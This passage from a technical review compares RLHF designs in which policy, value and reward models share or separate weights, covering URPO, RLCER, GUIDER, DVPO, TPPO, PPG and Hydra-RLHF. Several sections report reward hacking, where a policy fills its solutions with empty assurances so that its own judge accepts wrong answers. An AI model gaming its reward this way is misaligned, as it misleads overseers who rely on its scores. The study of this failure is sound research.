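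Lu and colleagues argue that the judge needs preference data from outside the model, or the model may learn to exploit its own errors. Their method, URPO, trains one network on three kinds of task at once. On maths and coding problems, a program checks the answer. On preference data, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward is the agreement between its ranking and the known one:

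$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Three answers form three pairs, so getting two pairs right earns a reward of 1/3. For each open-ended prompt, the model writes eight answers and scores them, and GRPO uses those scores as rewards. Open-ended prompts are added only after 100 steps on the other two kinds of task, so the model practises judging before it trains on its own scores.

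The case for sharing is strongest when one network serves as both policy and reward model. A fixed reward model may not keep up with an improving policy, and a separate one needs extra memory and its own training run. Sharing also lets the policy learn from preference data that normally trains only the reward model. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 42.24 for GRPO with a separate reward model that also generated its scores as text. URPO averaged 35.66 on maths benchmarks, against 32.66 for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, URPO was ahead on AlpacaEval but level on maths.

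These comparisons do not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because URPO's policy trained on preference data and the baseline policy did not. The paper also says that the unified model became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better answer. But that model had no open-ended prompts in its training mix, so it never trained on its own scores, and it reached only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. A model trained with self-scored prompts but without maths and code scored 84.70 on RewardBench. So a network can judge well after training on its own scores, though the paper gives no RewardBench result for the version with the best AlpacaEval score.

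### RLCER: one network solves the problem and writes the marking criteria

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCER, a method in which one set of weights plays two roles. The reasoner solves a maths problem, and the rubricator reads the solution and writes criteria for marking the reasoning, each worth a positive or negative number of points. One criterion might reward avoiding redundant counting. A separate, frozen verifier decides whether each solution meets each criterion, so the shared network never marks its own work directly.

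The reasoner writes eight solutions to each problem. A criterion is valid only if some of the solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the known answer. If four of the eight solutions are correct, a criterion met by three correct solutions and one wrong one has a correlation of 0.5 and passes, while a criterion met by two correct and two wrong solutions has a correlation of zero and fails. The correlation can't be calculated when all the solutions are correct or all are wrong.

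The reasoner earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a mark for its reasoning:

$$r_{\text{reasoner}} = r_{\text{answer}} + \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

Here $S$ is the total points from the valid criteria that the solution meets, and $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals possible. If the valid criteria are worth 3, 3 and −4 points, totals can run from −4 to 6. A solution that meets one of the 3-point criteria and the −4-point one has a total of −1 and a reasoning mark of 0.3. The mark always lies between 0 and 1, so a solution with a wrong answer earns at most 0 overall, however well it meets the rubricator's criteria, and one with a correct answer earns at least 1.

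The rubricator's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus 1 if it follows the required format:

$$r_{\text{rubricator}} = \frac{K_{\text{valid}}}{K} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria. If six out of ten are valid and the format is correct, it earns 1.6. Nothing in this reward pays the rubricator for giving the reasoner higher marks, which is the incentive that made the attached score in the worked example inflate itself.

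RLCER computes advantages separately for the two roles, then adds their PPO objectives:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}\big(\theta;\hat A^{\text{reasoner}}\big) + J_{\text{PPO}}\big(\theta;\hat A^{\text{rubricator}}\big)$$

Both gradients update the same weights $\theta$, so learning to solve problems changes how the network writes criteria, and vice versa. Training uses PPO rather than GRPO because the rubricator writes each set of criteria for a different solution, so its outputs do not form a group with a common prompt.

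Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, starting both from the same checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | 4B: answer reward only | 4B: RLCER | 8B: answer reward only | 8B: RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
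| AMC 2023 (maths) | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

The average gains are small, about 0.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.3 for the 8-billion one, and the paper's table doesn't show the spread between training runs. RLCER also had more help than the phrase "self-evolving" suggests, since both models first trained on 40,000 examples from a stronger model, half of them examples of writing criteria. This step was added because small models could not reliably follow the instructions for the two roles.

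A more informative test of the rubricator was an ablation that removed its validity reward and left only the reward for correct formatting. Its criteria then became no better at predicting correct answers during training, and they became easier for the reasoner to satisfy. With the validity reward restored, the criteria correlated increasingly well with correct answers and became harder to meet, so the reasoning marks fell. Accuracy was also higher with the validity reward, though both versions beat training on the final answer alone.

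Another experiment removed the reasoner's reward for correct answers and kept only the reasoning mark. Accuracy still improved, whereas random marks brought no improvement and led to sudden drops at around 200 steps. Training still relied on known answers, though, because RLCER's definition of a valid criterion depends on them. The experiments show that training the rubricator helps, but they don't show that sharing weights helps, because none of them gave the rubricator its own weights.

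### When the judge's training data teaches the policy

In OpenAI's attempt, training the policy was supposed to improve the reward model. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) uses shared weights for the opposite reason, as training the reward model is meant to improve the policy. Its method, GUIDER, trains a model to list the steps of a clinical decision and then answer a question about a patient. The base model knew too little about clinical guidelines to find good sequences of steps by trial and error.

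The same weights also act as a controller, which learns by imitation from annotated guideline paths. For each patient, the controller writes four plausible sequences of steps, and the program gives more weight to those that cover more of the annotated path. The policy receives a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, plus a small bonus if the answer is correct and its steps share words with the controller's. The program fixes these rewards before each update, then adds the controller's imitation loss to the policy's GRPO loss and takes one optimiser step.

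With Qwen3-14B, GUIDER scored highest on both accuracy (82.5) and adherence to guidelines (73.5). Training on answers alone gave 80.1 and 54.5, while imitating the annotated paths first and then using them to compute rewards gave 68.2 and 71.6. The untrained model scored 52.3 and 47.2.

The policy and the controller share weights, so their steps may agree simply because the same network generated both. Any mistake in the controller's steps also enters the reward. The comparison with the annotated path limits these problems but doesn't remove them. Bhatt and Zitnik suggest that a separate controller with better knowledge of guidelines could give a more reliable reward, but they did not test one.

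### Long training against a model's own judgements

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested more directly whether the judge should share the policy's current weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths. After each solution, they asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The judge was either the policy itself, whose weights changed during training, or a copy frozen at the start of training.

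With the changing judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on known answers. The frozen copy did about as well, so sharing the current weights made little difference at this length of training.

With much longer training, however, the reward from the changing judge kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge marked wrong answers as correct. Averaging its verdict with those of three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

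Accuracy also began to decline after a peak when the only judge was a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 model, so shared weights were not the whole cause. That decline is ordinary over-optimisation. The longest runs all included the changing judge, so they do not show whether a frozen copy of the policy would have lasted longer.

Giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10% of them and slipped slightly when it had answers for only 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness. They did not test that explanation, and the result comes from one fairly easy set of maths problems.

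A similar collapse occurred without any judging prompt in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In extended training, this reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The policy had moved far from the base model and learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that an update on one training problem changes the model's answers to the others. Earlier theory treated each problem separately, with training making the model more confident in whichever answer it already favoured. In the paper's experiments, collapse became worse with more training problems, although the paper also identifies an effect between problems that can protect against it. Correcting the imbalance in how often the network gave each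 answer did not remove the instability, which reappeared in another form, and accuracy still suffered.

### Whether sharing depends on an outside check

The systems that avoided collapse all had information from outside the model, but few of the experiments removed it to see what would happen.

| System | Outside check | Result without it | Tested against a judge with separate weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
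| URPO | Preference rankings, plus known answers for maths and code | Without the rankings, 62.39 on RewardBench, against about 85 with them | Yes, but the policies trained on different data |
| RLCER | Known answers | Not tested | No |
| GUIDER | Annotated guideline paths and known answers | Not tested | No |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Known answers for 1–10% of problems | Accuracy collapsed in long training | Yes, with little difference in shorter runs |

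*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this dependence. A reward computed from the policy's own outputs changes as the policy changes and can reinforce arbitrary habits, whereas a program that checks arithmetic or runs code stays equally reliable. The 1% result suggests that the check does not have to cover every answer. It does not have to be a program either, since URPO's rankings came from people and other AI models.

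OpenAI's shared network failed because of an imbalance in its training data, with 60,000 comparisons for the reward head and 2 million episodes for the policy. The later systems mostly avoid this. URPO's best all-round mix had equal shares of preference data, checkable problems and open-ended prompts. RLCER has the rubricator write one set of criteria for every solution, and known answers supply its reward, so it needs no human labels for judging. GUIDER has an annotated path for every patient. In each case, the network trains about as much on judging as on answering, without dozens of passes over a small set of labels.

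GUIDER's main run also lasted only about 655 updates, so it provides little evidence about the late collapses. RLCER ran for up to 1,500 steps, but only on problems with known answers. Developers most need a reward model for tasks without known answers, and Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether RLCER would work on those.

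## OpenAI's 2020 summarisation models: separate networks for policy and value

In OpenAI's 2019 system, the reward model had its own network, but the policy and value model shared one. In its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI gave the policy and value model separate networks with no shared weights. The project trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons. The policy, value model and reward model were all the same size.

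The researchers used separate networks mainly because, in a shared network, updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. This also let them start the value model as a copy of the trained reward model.

### The ablation and its limits

In appendix G.1, Stiennon and colleagues plot the reward obtained with a separate value network and with the shared network of 2019, and conclude that separate networks are clearly better. They do not state the size of the gap, the number of runs or the weight on the value loss in the text. The figure's caption describes the value function as separate from the reward model, but the text describes it as separate from the policy. The text is probably right, since it matches the design in the main paper.

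Reward is also a weak measure, because a policy can raise its reward without writing better summaries, and the appendix has no human comparison of the two designs. A separate value network can also start from the reward model, which a shared network can't do without giving up the policy's own starting weights. The appendix doesn't specify how the separate network started in this experiment. If it started from the reward model, some of the gap may come from a better critic, and only the rest from less damage to the policy. A third run, with a separate value network started from the supervised model, would have distinguished the two explanations.

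The project's overall results do not isolate the effect of separate networks either. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. But OpenAI had also moved to larger models and better-supervised labelling since 2019, so the result reflects the combined effect of the whole method.

Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that separate networks need more memory. Training a network with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages. A separate value model of 6.7 billion parameters would therefore add about 107 gigabytes because it has to be trained, while a frozen model of the same size needs about 13. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, estimates that a critic typically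 doubles the memory PPO needs.

Sharing one network between the policy and critic also reduces computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that this is the only arrangement of the models that requires less total work than ordinary PPO. The saving is smaller if the critic is already small, which separate networks make possible. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses several small critics and reports better results than classic PPO on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

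### How the value loss interferes with the policy

In a shared backbone, each weight receives the sum of two gradients:

$$g = g_{\text{policy}} + c\,g_{\text{value}}$$

where $c$ is the weight on the value loss. The value gradient can be far larger, especially at the start. Where a program rescales the advantages, the policy's gradient stays moderate, but the value gradient grows with the prediction error, and a new value head makes large errors.

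Training programs also limit the overall length, or norm, of the gradient. If it exceeds a threshold, often 1, they shrink the whole gradient to that length and keep its direction. This gradient clipping is unrelated to PPO's clipping of probability ratios. Suppose the policy gradient has length 0.5, the value gradient has length 10, the two are at right angles, and $c=1$. Then

$$\lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{0.5^2+10^2} \approx 10.01, \qquad \frac{0.5}{10.01} \approx 0.05$$

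The policy's gradient by itself would have stayed under the limit and kept its full length. Clipping cuts it to a tenth of that length, and nearly the whole step goes toward reducing the value loss. Lowering $c$ to 0.1 would leave the policy's gradient with a length of 0.45, but the best value of $c$ changes as the critic's errors shrink.

The large value step can do damage of its own. A small step at right angles to the policy gradient leaves the policy loss almost unchanged. But that loss covers only the answers in the current batch, so the step can still change how the model writes everything else, and the loss does not counteract this. The KL penalty takes effect only later, through the rewards of new answers. Stiennon and colleagues probably had this kind of damage in mind.

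If the gradients point even slightly against each other, the combined step makes the policy loss worse. For a small step, this happens when the policy gradient's dot product with the sum is negative:

$$g_{\text{policy}}\cdot g = 0.5^2 + (0.5)(10)\cos\alpha < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \cos\alpha < -0.05$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. An angle of 93 degrees is enough.

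### Gradient clipping can couple separate networks

Adding the losses of two separate networks is harmless unless the program then clips all their gradients together. In that case the joint norm is again 10.01 and the policy again keeps only 0.05. The value network's errors then affect how far the policy moves, even though no value gradient reaches it. Clipping each network's gradients by their own norm prevents this.

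| Arrangement | Policy gradient after clipping to 1 | Value gradient after clipping to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared backbone, $c=1$ | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Shared backbone, $c=0.1$ | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Separate networks, clipped together, $c=1$ | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Separate networks, clipped separately, $c=1$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *S3AC* that the same thing can happen inside a single critic. Their value head multiplies the backbone's output $h$ by weights $w$ to get a prediction. If the error is $e$, the gradient for the head's weights is $e\,h$, while the gradient that enters the backbone is $e\,w$. The head's weights start very small, so the second gradient is much shorter. With 4,096 numbers in $h$, each around 1 in size, and their recommended starting weights, it would be about 4,000 times shorter. If the head's gradient pushes the norm of the critic's whole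 gradient above the clipping threshold of 1, clipping shrinks both parts and leaves almost nothing for the backbone. Shen and colleagues raised the critic's threshold from 1 to 10.

Adam partly offsets the effect of clipping. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If clipping made every gradient ten times smaller throughout training, both quantities would shrink tenfold and the steps would stay the same.

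In practice the amount of clipping varies, and the two averages respond at different speeds. With common settings, the first covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000. If a policy weight has a steady gradient and the critic's errors suddenly cause clipping to shrink it tenfold, the weight's steps fall to about 40% of their usual size after 10 updates and to about a tenth after 50, then take thousands of updates to recover. It is arguably more dangerous when heavy clipping stops because the critic has settled, since the policy's steps then briefly grow to about five times their usual size.

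Adam also can't separate the two losses in a shared backbone, because it receives only the gradient of their sum. If a weight's value gradient is much larger than its policy gradient, the value gradient largely determines the direction of that weight's update too.

### Sharing a backbone while limiting the value gradient

One compromise that takes less compute keeps a single backbone but detaches its output before the value head, so the value loss trains only the head. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a multimodal language model to navigate using sound and depth, does this to stop the critic from distorting features the policy needs. The compute-heavy backbone still runs only once for both. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses the same arrangement for language-model agents, with a small two-layer value head. The drawback is that the critic can't shape its input features, which keep changing as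 the policy trains.

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, a 2025 study of simulated control tasks, provides some evidence for blocking the critic's gradient. Separate backbones and a shared backbone with blocked critic gradients performed about equally well, but training collapsed when the actor and critic losses both updated the shared backbone. The models weren't language models and were trained with a different algorithm, so the result may not carry over to RLHF.

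Another approach lets the value gradient reach the policy's backbone but trains the critic first. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained language models to decide when a question needs a search or a calculation. Their value head shares the policy's backbone, which both losses update. They report that, without a warm-up, random early gradients from the critic corrupt the backbone and the policy has to unlearn the damage. Their warm-up trains the critic on the base model's answers before PPO starts. It also updates the backbone, but at a learning rate ten times smaller than the head's.

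Skipping the warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by about 9 percentage points on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts. It also made the critic much less accurate, raising its calibration error from 0.043 to 0.238. The lower score could therefore come from inaccurate advantage estimates as well as from damage to the backbone.

Developers can also freeze the backbone and train small adapters on top of it, as Hydra-RLHF does.

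### Phasic Policy Gradient

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, another OpenAI project, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found it critical for the policy and value function to share features, the opposite of what the summarisation project had found. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The results probably differ because the game-playing agents had to learn to interpret pixels from scratch, and predicting future rewards helped them do so. A pretrained language model already has useful features, which training a shared value function could damage.

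Their method, PPG, tries to share features without the interference. It alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy and value function have separate networks and train with the usual PPO losses, making one pass over each of 32 batches. The program saves the game states and value targets. The auxiliary phase then makes six passes over the saved data, training the policy network through an extra value head with this loss:

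$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\big(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2\right] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the extra head's prediction and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before this phase. The first term transfers, or distils, features useful for predicting value into the policy's backbone. The second penalises any change in the policy's behaviour on the saved states, with $\beta_{\text{clone}}$ set to 1. Ordinary PPO with a shared backbone has no such term to limit changes to the policy while the value loss updates its weights. The extra head is used only to distil these features, and the separate value network still supplies the predictions used to compute advantages.

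PPG needed fewer game steps to learn than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. Cobbe and colleagues show this in training curves, from three runs where feasible, but give no overall figure. In other experiments, PPO worked best with three passes over each batch, while PPG's policy needed only one, so PPO's extra passes probably helped mainly by training the value function. A shared network makes it hard to give the two losses different numbers of passes. Running PPG's auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, and the researchers think this shows that some interference remains.

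PPG normally uses about twice as many parameters as PPO with a shared network. A single-network version of PPG avoids this and performed almost as well as the two-network version. It detaches the value head's input during the policy phase and lets the value gradient through during the auxiliary phase.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A search for recent papers found no direct comparison of shared and separate networks for a text-only language model. The closest comparison is in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which trained OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Giving the critic its own backbone led to similar rewards as sharing the policy's backbone, but training was 35% slower and needed 83% more GPU memory. Each experiment used two random seeds.

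That result gives no reason to use a second backbone, at least in robot control. It doesn't overturn the 2020 ablation, because the tasks and models differ. If OpenAI's separate critic started from the reward model, it also had an advantage that a robot critic would not normally have.

### Freezing the value model before policy training

Interference also disappears if the value model never trains alongside the policy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. DVPO trains a value model on the data that would normally train a reward model, freezes it, and then uses it in place of both the reward model and the PPO critic. They argue that without new feedback, a critic trained on the reward model's scores learns nothing that wasn't already in the preference data.

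After each token of an answer, the value model estimates the final reward. Huang and colleagues also give it examples of the policy's answers to other prompts, to make it useful for different policies. It learns by making each estimate match the reward at that token plus its estimate for the next token. During policy training, DVPO uses these estimates directly as the advantages in PPO's loss.

The table compares DVPO with PPO and GRPO on two tests in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Higher scores are better.

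| Starting model | Arena-Hard: PPO | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DVPO | AlpacaEval 2: PPO | AlpacaEval 2: GRPO | AlpacaEval 2: DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 11.54 | 10.86 | 12.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.14 | 10.27 | 11.33 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 | 19.62 | 27.19 | 27.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 34.98 | 35.17 | 42.59 |

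DVPO leads throughout, though only slightly on the 8-billion-parameter base model. Huang and colleagues also report that it uses 30–40% less GPU memory and takes 30–45% less time to train. On held-out preference data, the frozen model scored 68.1, compared with 60.6 for the critic from a PPO run on Llama 3 8B. That test favours the frozen model because the answers came from many different models, while a PPO critic is trained to score the answers of one policy.

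The main objection to freezing the value model is that the value of an unfinished answer depends on which model finishes it. A strong model might complete a half-written proof that a weak one could not. Huang and colleagues prove that their method and the usual one give nearly the same policy gradient, but the proof assumes that the frozen model accurately estimates the current policy's values, which may no longer be true late in training. They accept that a frozen value model may fail if the policy changes a lot, and suggest periodically updating it with new preference data.

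Errors in the value model also matter more in DVPO than in PPO. PPO uses its critic as a baseline, and with $\lambda=1$ the critic's errors add noise without changing the average policy gradient. In DVPO, the value model is the only source of reward during policy training, so the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, just as it can exploit a frozen reward model.

### A separate critic can still be a poor one

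Separation protects the policy's weights, but the policy still learns from the critic's predictions. In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested how good those predictions are on maths problems with checkable answers. They cut answers off at nine points and had the policy finish each one up to 128 times, which gave a direct estimate of its chance of success from there. They then checked whether an ordinary PPO critic could tell if that chance had risen or fallen between one point and the next. The critic did no better than chance: it was right 50.3% of the time at the first point and 45.9% at the last.

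Their alternative, Tracking-Value PPO, builds the critic from changes in the chance of success. If $V_t$ is the chance of success before token $a_t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

For example, suppose the chance of success is 50%, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the next token is three times as common in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds become 3 to 1 and the chance rises to 75%. If the following token is nine times as common in answers that fail as in answers that succeed, the odds fall to 1 to 3 and the chance to 25%. TPPO's critic outputs one number for each position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It learns only from whether the finished answer was correct.

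With eight answers per prompt, TPPO averaged 41.6% accuracy on seven maths tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. For Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO averaged 45.9%, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, PPO reduced Qwen3.5-9B's score from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%.

It is less clear why such a modest improvement in the critic helps so much. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained both critics with the same loss, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard one. The gap was larger during full training, at about 4 to 7 percentage points after the first checkpoint, and TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often. The choice of loss also matters, since TPPO deteriorated early in training when squared error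 replaced the cross-entropy loss.

The TPPO experiments use models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the method assumes that an answer either succeeds or fails. A preference-trained reward model gives a continuous score, so TPPO would need changes before it could replace the critic in RLHF.

### What GRPO gains and loses without a value model

GRPO has no critic, so no value gradient can interfere with the policy or use up its share of a gradient-clipping limit. It also needs no memory for a second trainable network.

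Because GRPO has no critic, the policy has to write several answers to every prompt so that their average reward can be used instead, and each group has to wait for its slowest answer. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the mistake that made it fail.

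Some critic-free methods sample only one answer per prompt and compare its reward with the batch average, which doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the batch average is zero, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 on any prompt. An accurate critic would predict 0.8 for a prompt the policy solves 90% of the time and −0.8 for one it solves 10% of the time, so a wrong answer would have an advantage of −1.8 on the first and −0.2 on the second. The advantage is larger in magnitude on the easier prompt, where a failure is more informative.

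Shen and colleagues tested whether a carefully trained critic is worth the extra resources it needs in large models. They pretrained it on answers from policies of different strengths, so that its training data included enough long, correct solutions. During policy training, they trained the critic for two passes over each batch and the policy for one. The table gives average benchmark scores against GRPO-X, an updated version of GRPO, with several answers per prompt.

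| Model | GRPO-X | S3AC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35B | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2, 397B | 85.1 | 87.3 |

For the three smaller models, S3AC also used the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, which accounts for some of the gain. S3AC trained the largest model on uniformly sampled prompts, so that model's 2.2-point improvement is better evidence that the critic's advantage estimates help.

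The critic made a bigger difference with one answer per prompt. On the 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC reached 80.9, while two critic-free methods peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. On R1-Distill, however, the critic-free method FlashREINFORCE scored 30.4 with one answer per prompt, slightly ahead of S3AC's 29.8.

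## Hydra-RLHF: one frozen backbone with separate adapters

Keeping every network separate takes a lot of GPU memory, mostly for the networks being trained. With 7-billion-parameter models in a 16-bit format, the four sets of weights take 14 gigabytes each, or 56 in total. The policy and the value model each need another 14 gigabytes for gradients, plus 84 for Adam's two running averages and a 32-bit copy of the weights. These additional 196 gigabytes bring the total to 252, more than three 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results saved for the backward pass.

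Much of this memory holds duplicates. When PPO begins, the policy is identical to the reference model, and the value model usually is to the reward model. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, exploited this in Hydra-RLHF, a Microsoft project that keeps one frozen backbone in memory and trains small adapters on top of it. The adapters are of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes the output $h$ of a layer as follows:

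$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ is its frozen weight matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are two thin trainable matrices. The rank $r$ sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. At Hydra's rank of 128, a layer with 17 million weights gets an adapter with about 1 million. Adapting all the linear layers of Llama 7B adds about 320 million trainable weights, under 5% of the model.

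| Held in memory (GB) | Four full models | One backbone, two adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Full models' weights | 56 | 14 |
| Adapter weights | 0 | 1.3 |
| Gradients | 28 | 1.3 |
| Adam's averages and 32-bit copies | 168 | 7.7 |
| Total | 252 | about 24 |

### How one backbone becomes four models

The first stage trains the whole network, with a language head and a reward head on the same backbone. The loss is

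$$L = L_{\text{LM}}(x,y_w) + 0.1\,L_{\text{RM}}(x,y_w,y_l)$$

where the first term makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more probable and the second is the usual pairwise comparison loss. Every training example therefore needs a rejected answer as well as a preferred one, which rules out ordinary supervised datasets. If people have ranked four answers to a prompt, a separate reward model can learn from all six pairs. Hydra uses only the three pairs that contain the best answer, because the language head would otherwise learn to write the others too.

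This stage resembles the shared network that OpenAI gave up on in 2019, but both heads learn from the same examples, which avoids the imbalance OpenAI blamed. Joint training did no visible harm with Llama 7B. The reward head picked the preferred answer at least as often as a separate reward model on all four datasets, and much more often on a mix of assistant dialogues (85.5% against 76.8%). The jointly trained OPT 1.3B, a smaller model, wrote worse answers than an ordinary supervised one, and Santacroce and colleagues suspect it lacked the capacity for both jobs.

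The second stage freezes the network and adds one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. Each round of PPO then has four steps:

1. With the policy's adapter on, the network writes answers.
2. With the value model's adapter on, it predicts their rewards.
3. With both adapters off, it provides the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's score.
4. The program computes advantages from these numbers and updates the two adapters.

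Because $B$ starts at zero, a new adapter has no effect, and the policy and value model start out as if the program had copied them.

### Why the reward model stays fixed

Hydra freezes all the shared weights, because detaching the score would not stop policy training from changing a shared backbone. Gradients still pass back through the frozen layers to adapters lower down, but the optimiser changes only the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. With the adapters off, the layer computes $Wx$, as it did before PPO.

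Suppose the reward model has a single weight of 2 and the input is 0.5, which gives a score of 1. If training brings the value model's adapter to 0.4, the value model predicts $(2 + 0.4)\times 0.5 = 1.2$. Switching the adapter off returns the score to 1, no matter how long training has run.

### Mistakes that break the protection

The simplest mistake is to leave an adapter on during scoring. With the value model's adapter on, the score in the example is 1.2, the same as the prediction. The value model then learns from its own output minus the KL penalty, as it does when one object serves as both critic and reward model. With the policy's adapter on, every policy update can change the scores. If the program also computes the reference probabilities with that adapter on, it compares the policy with itself, and the KL penalty disappears. These errors don't show up before the first update, because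 the adapters have no effect until then. The original reward model remains intact, and switching the adapter off recovers it.

Merging an adapter into the backbone does change the reward model. The weight becomes 2.4, and the score stays at 1.2 even with the adapter off. Merging is useful because a merged model generates text faster. verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support* describes an option to merge the policy's adapter before sending the weights to the engine that generates answers. This is safe for the reward model if the trainer's own backbone keeps its original weights.

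Adding an adapter to the backbone's weights and then subtracting it may not restore the original weights exactly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1.003, which rounds to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961. Keeping an untouched copy of the weights avoids the problem but uses some of the memory that sharing saved.

A trainable reward head is a third way to lose the protection. If the value model shares the reward model's head and its loss updates that head, switching off the adapters doesn't undo the change, because the head isn't part of an adapter. The value model needs its own copy of the head, or the program has to freeze the shared head and train the value model only through its adapter.

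Some adapter settings can change the backbone itself. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation warns that if LoRA also trains the layers' bias terms, the model won't return to its original output when the adapters are off. Two of the initialisation methods it offers, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, modify the backbone before training starts. Using either one on a finished reward model may change its scores before PPO makes any updates.

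A cache can also carry an adapter's influence into the score. Language models cache intermediate results, called keys and values, so that they don't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Hugging Face warns that a cache filled while an adapter is on is "tainted" and that the base model can't use it. If a program saved time by scoring answers from the policy's cache, the reward model would therefore receive inputs computed partly by the policy, even with the adapters off.

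### Separate adapters compared with a joined one

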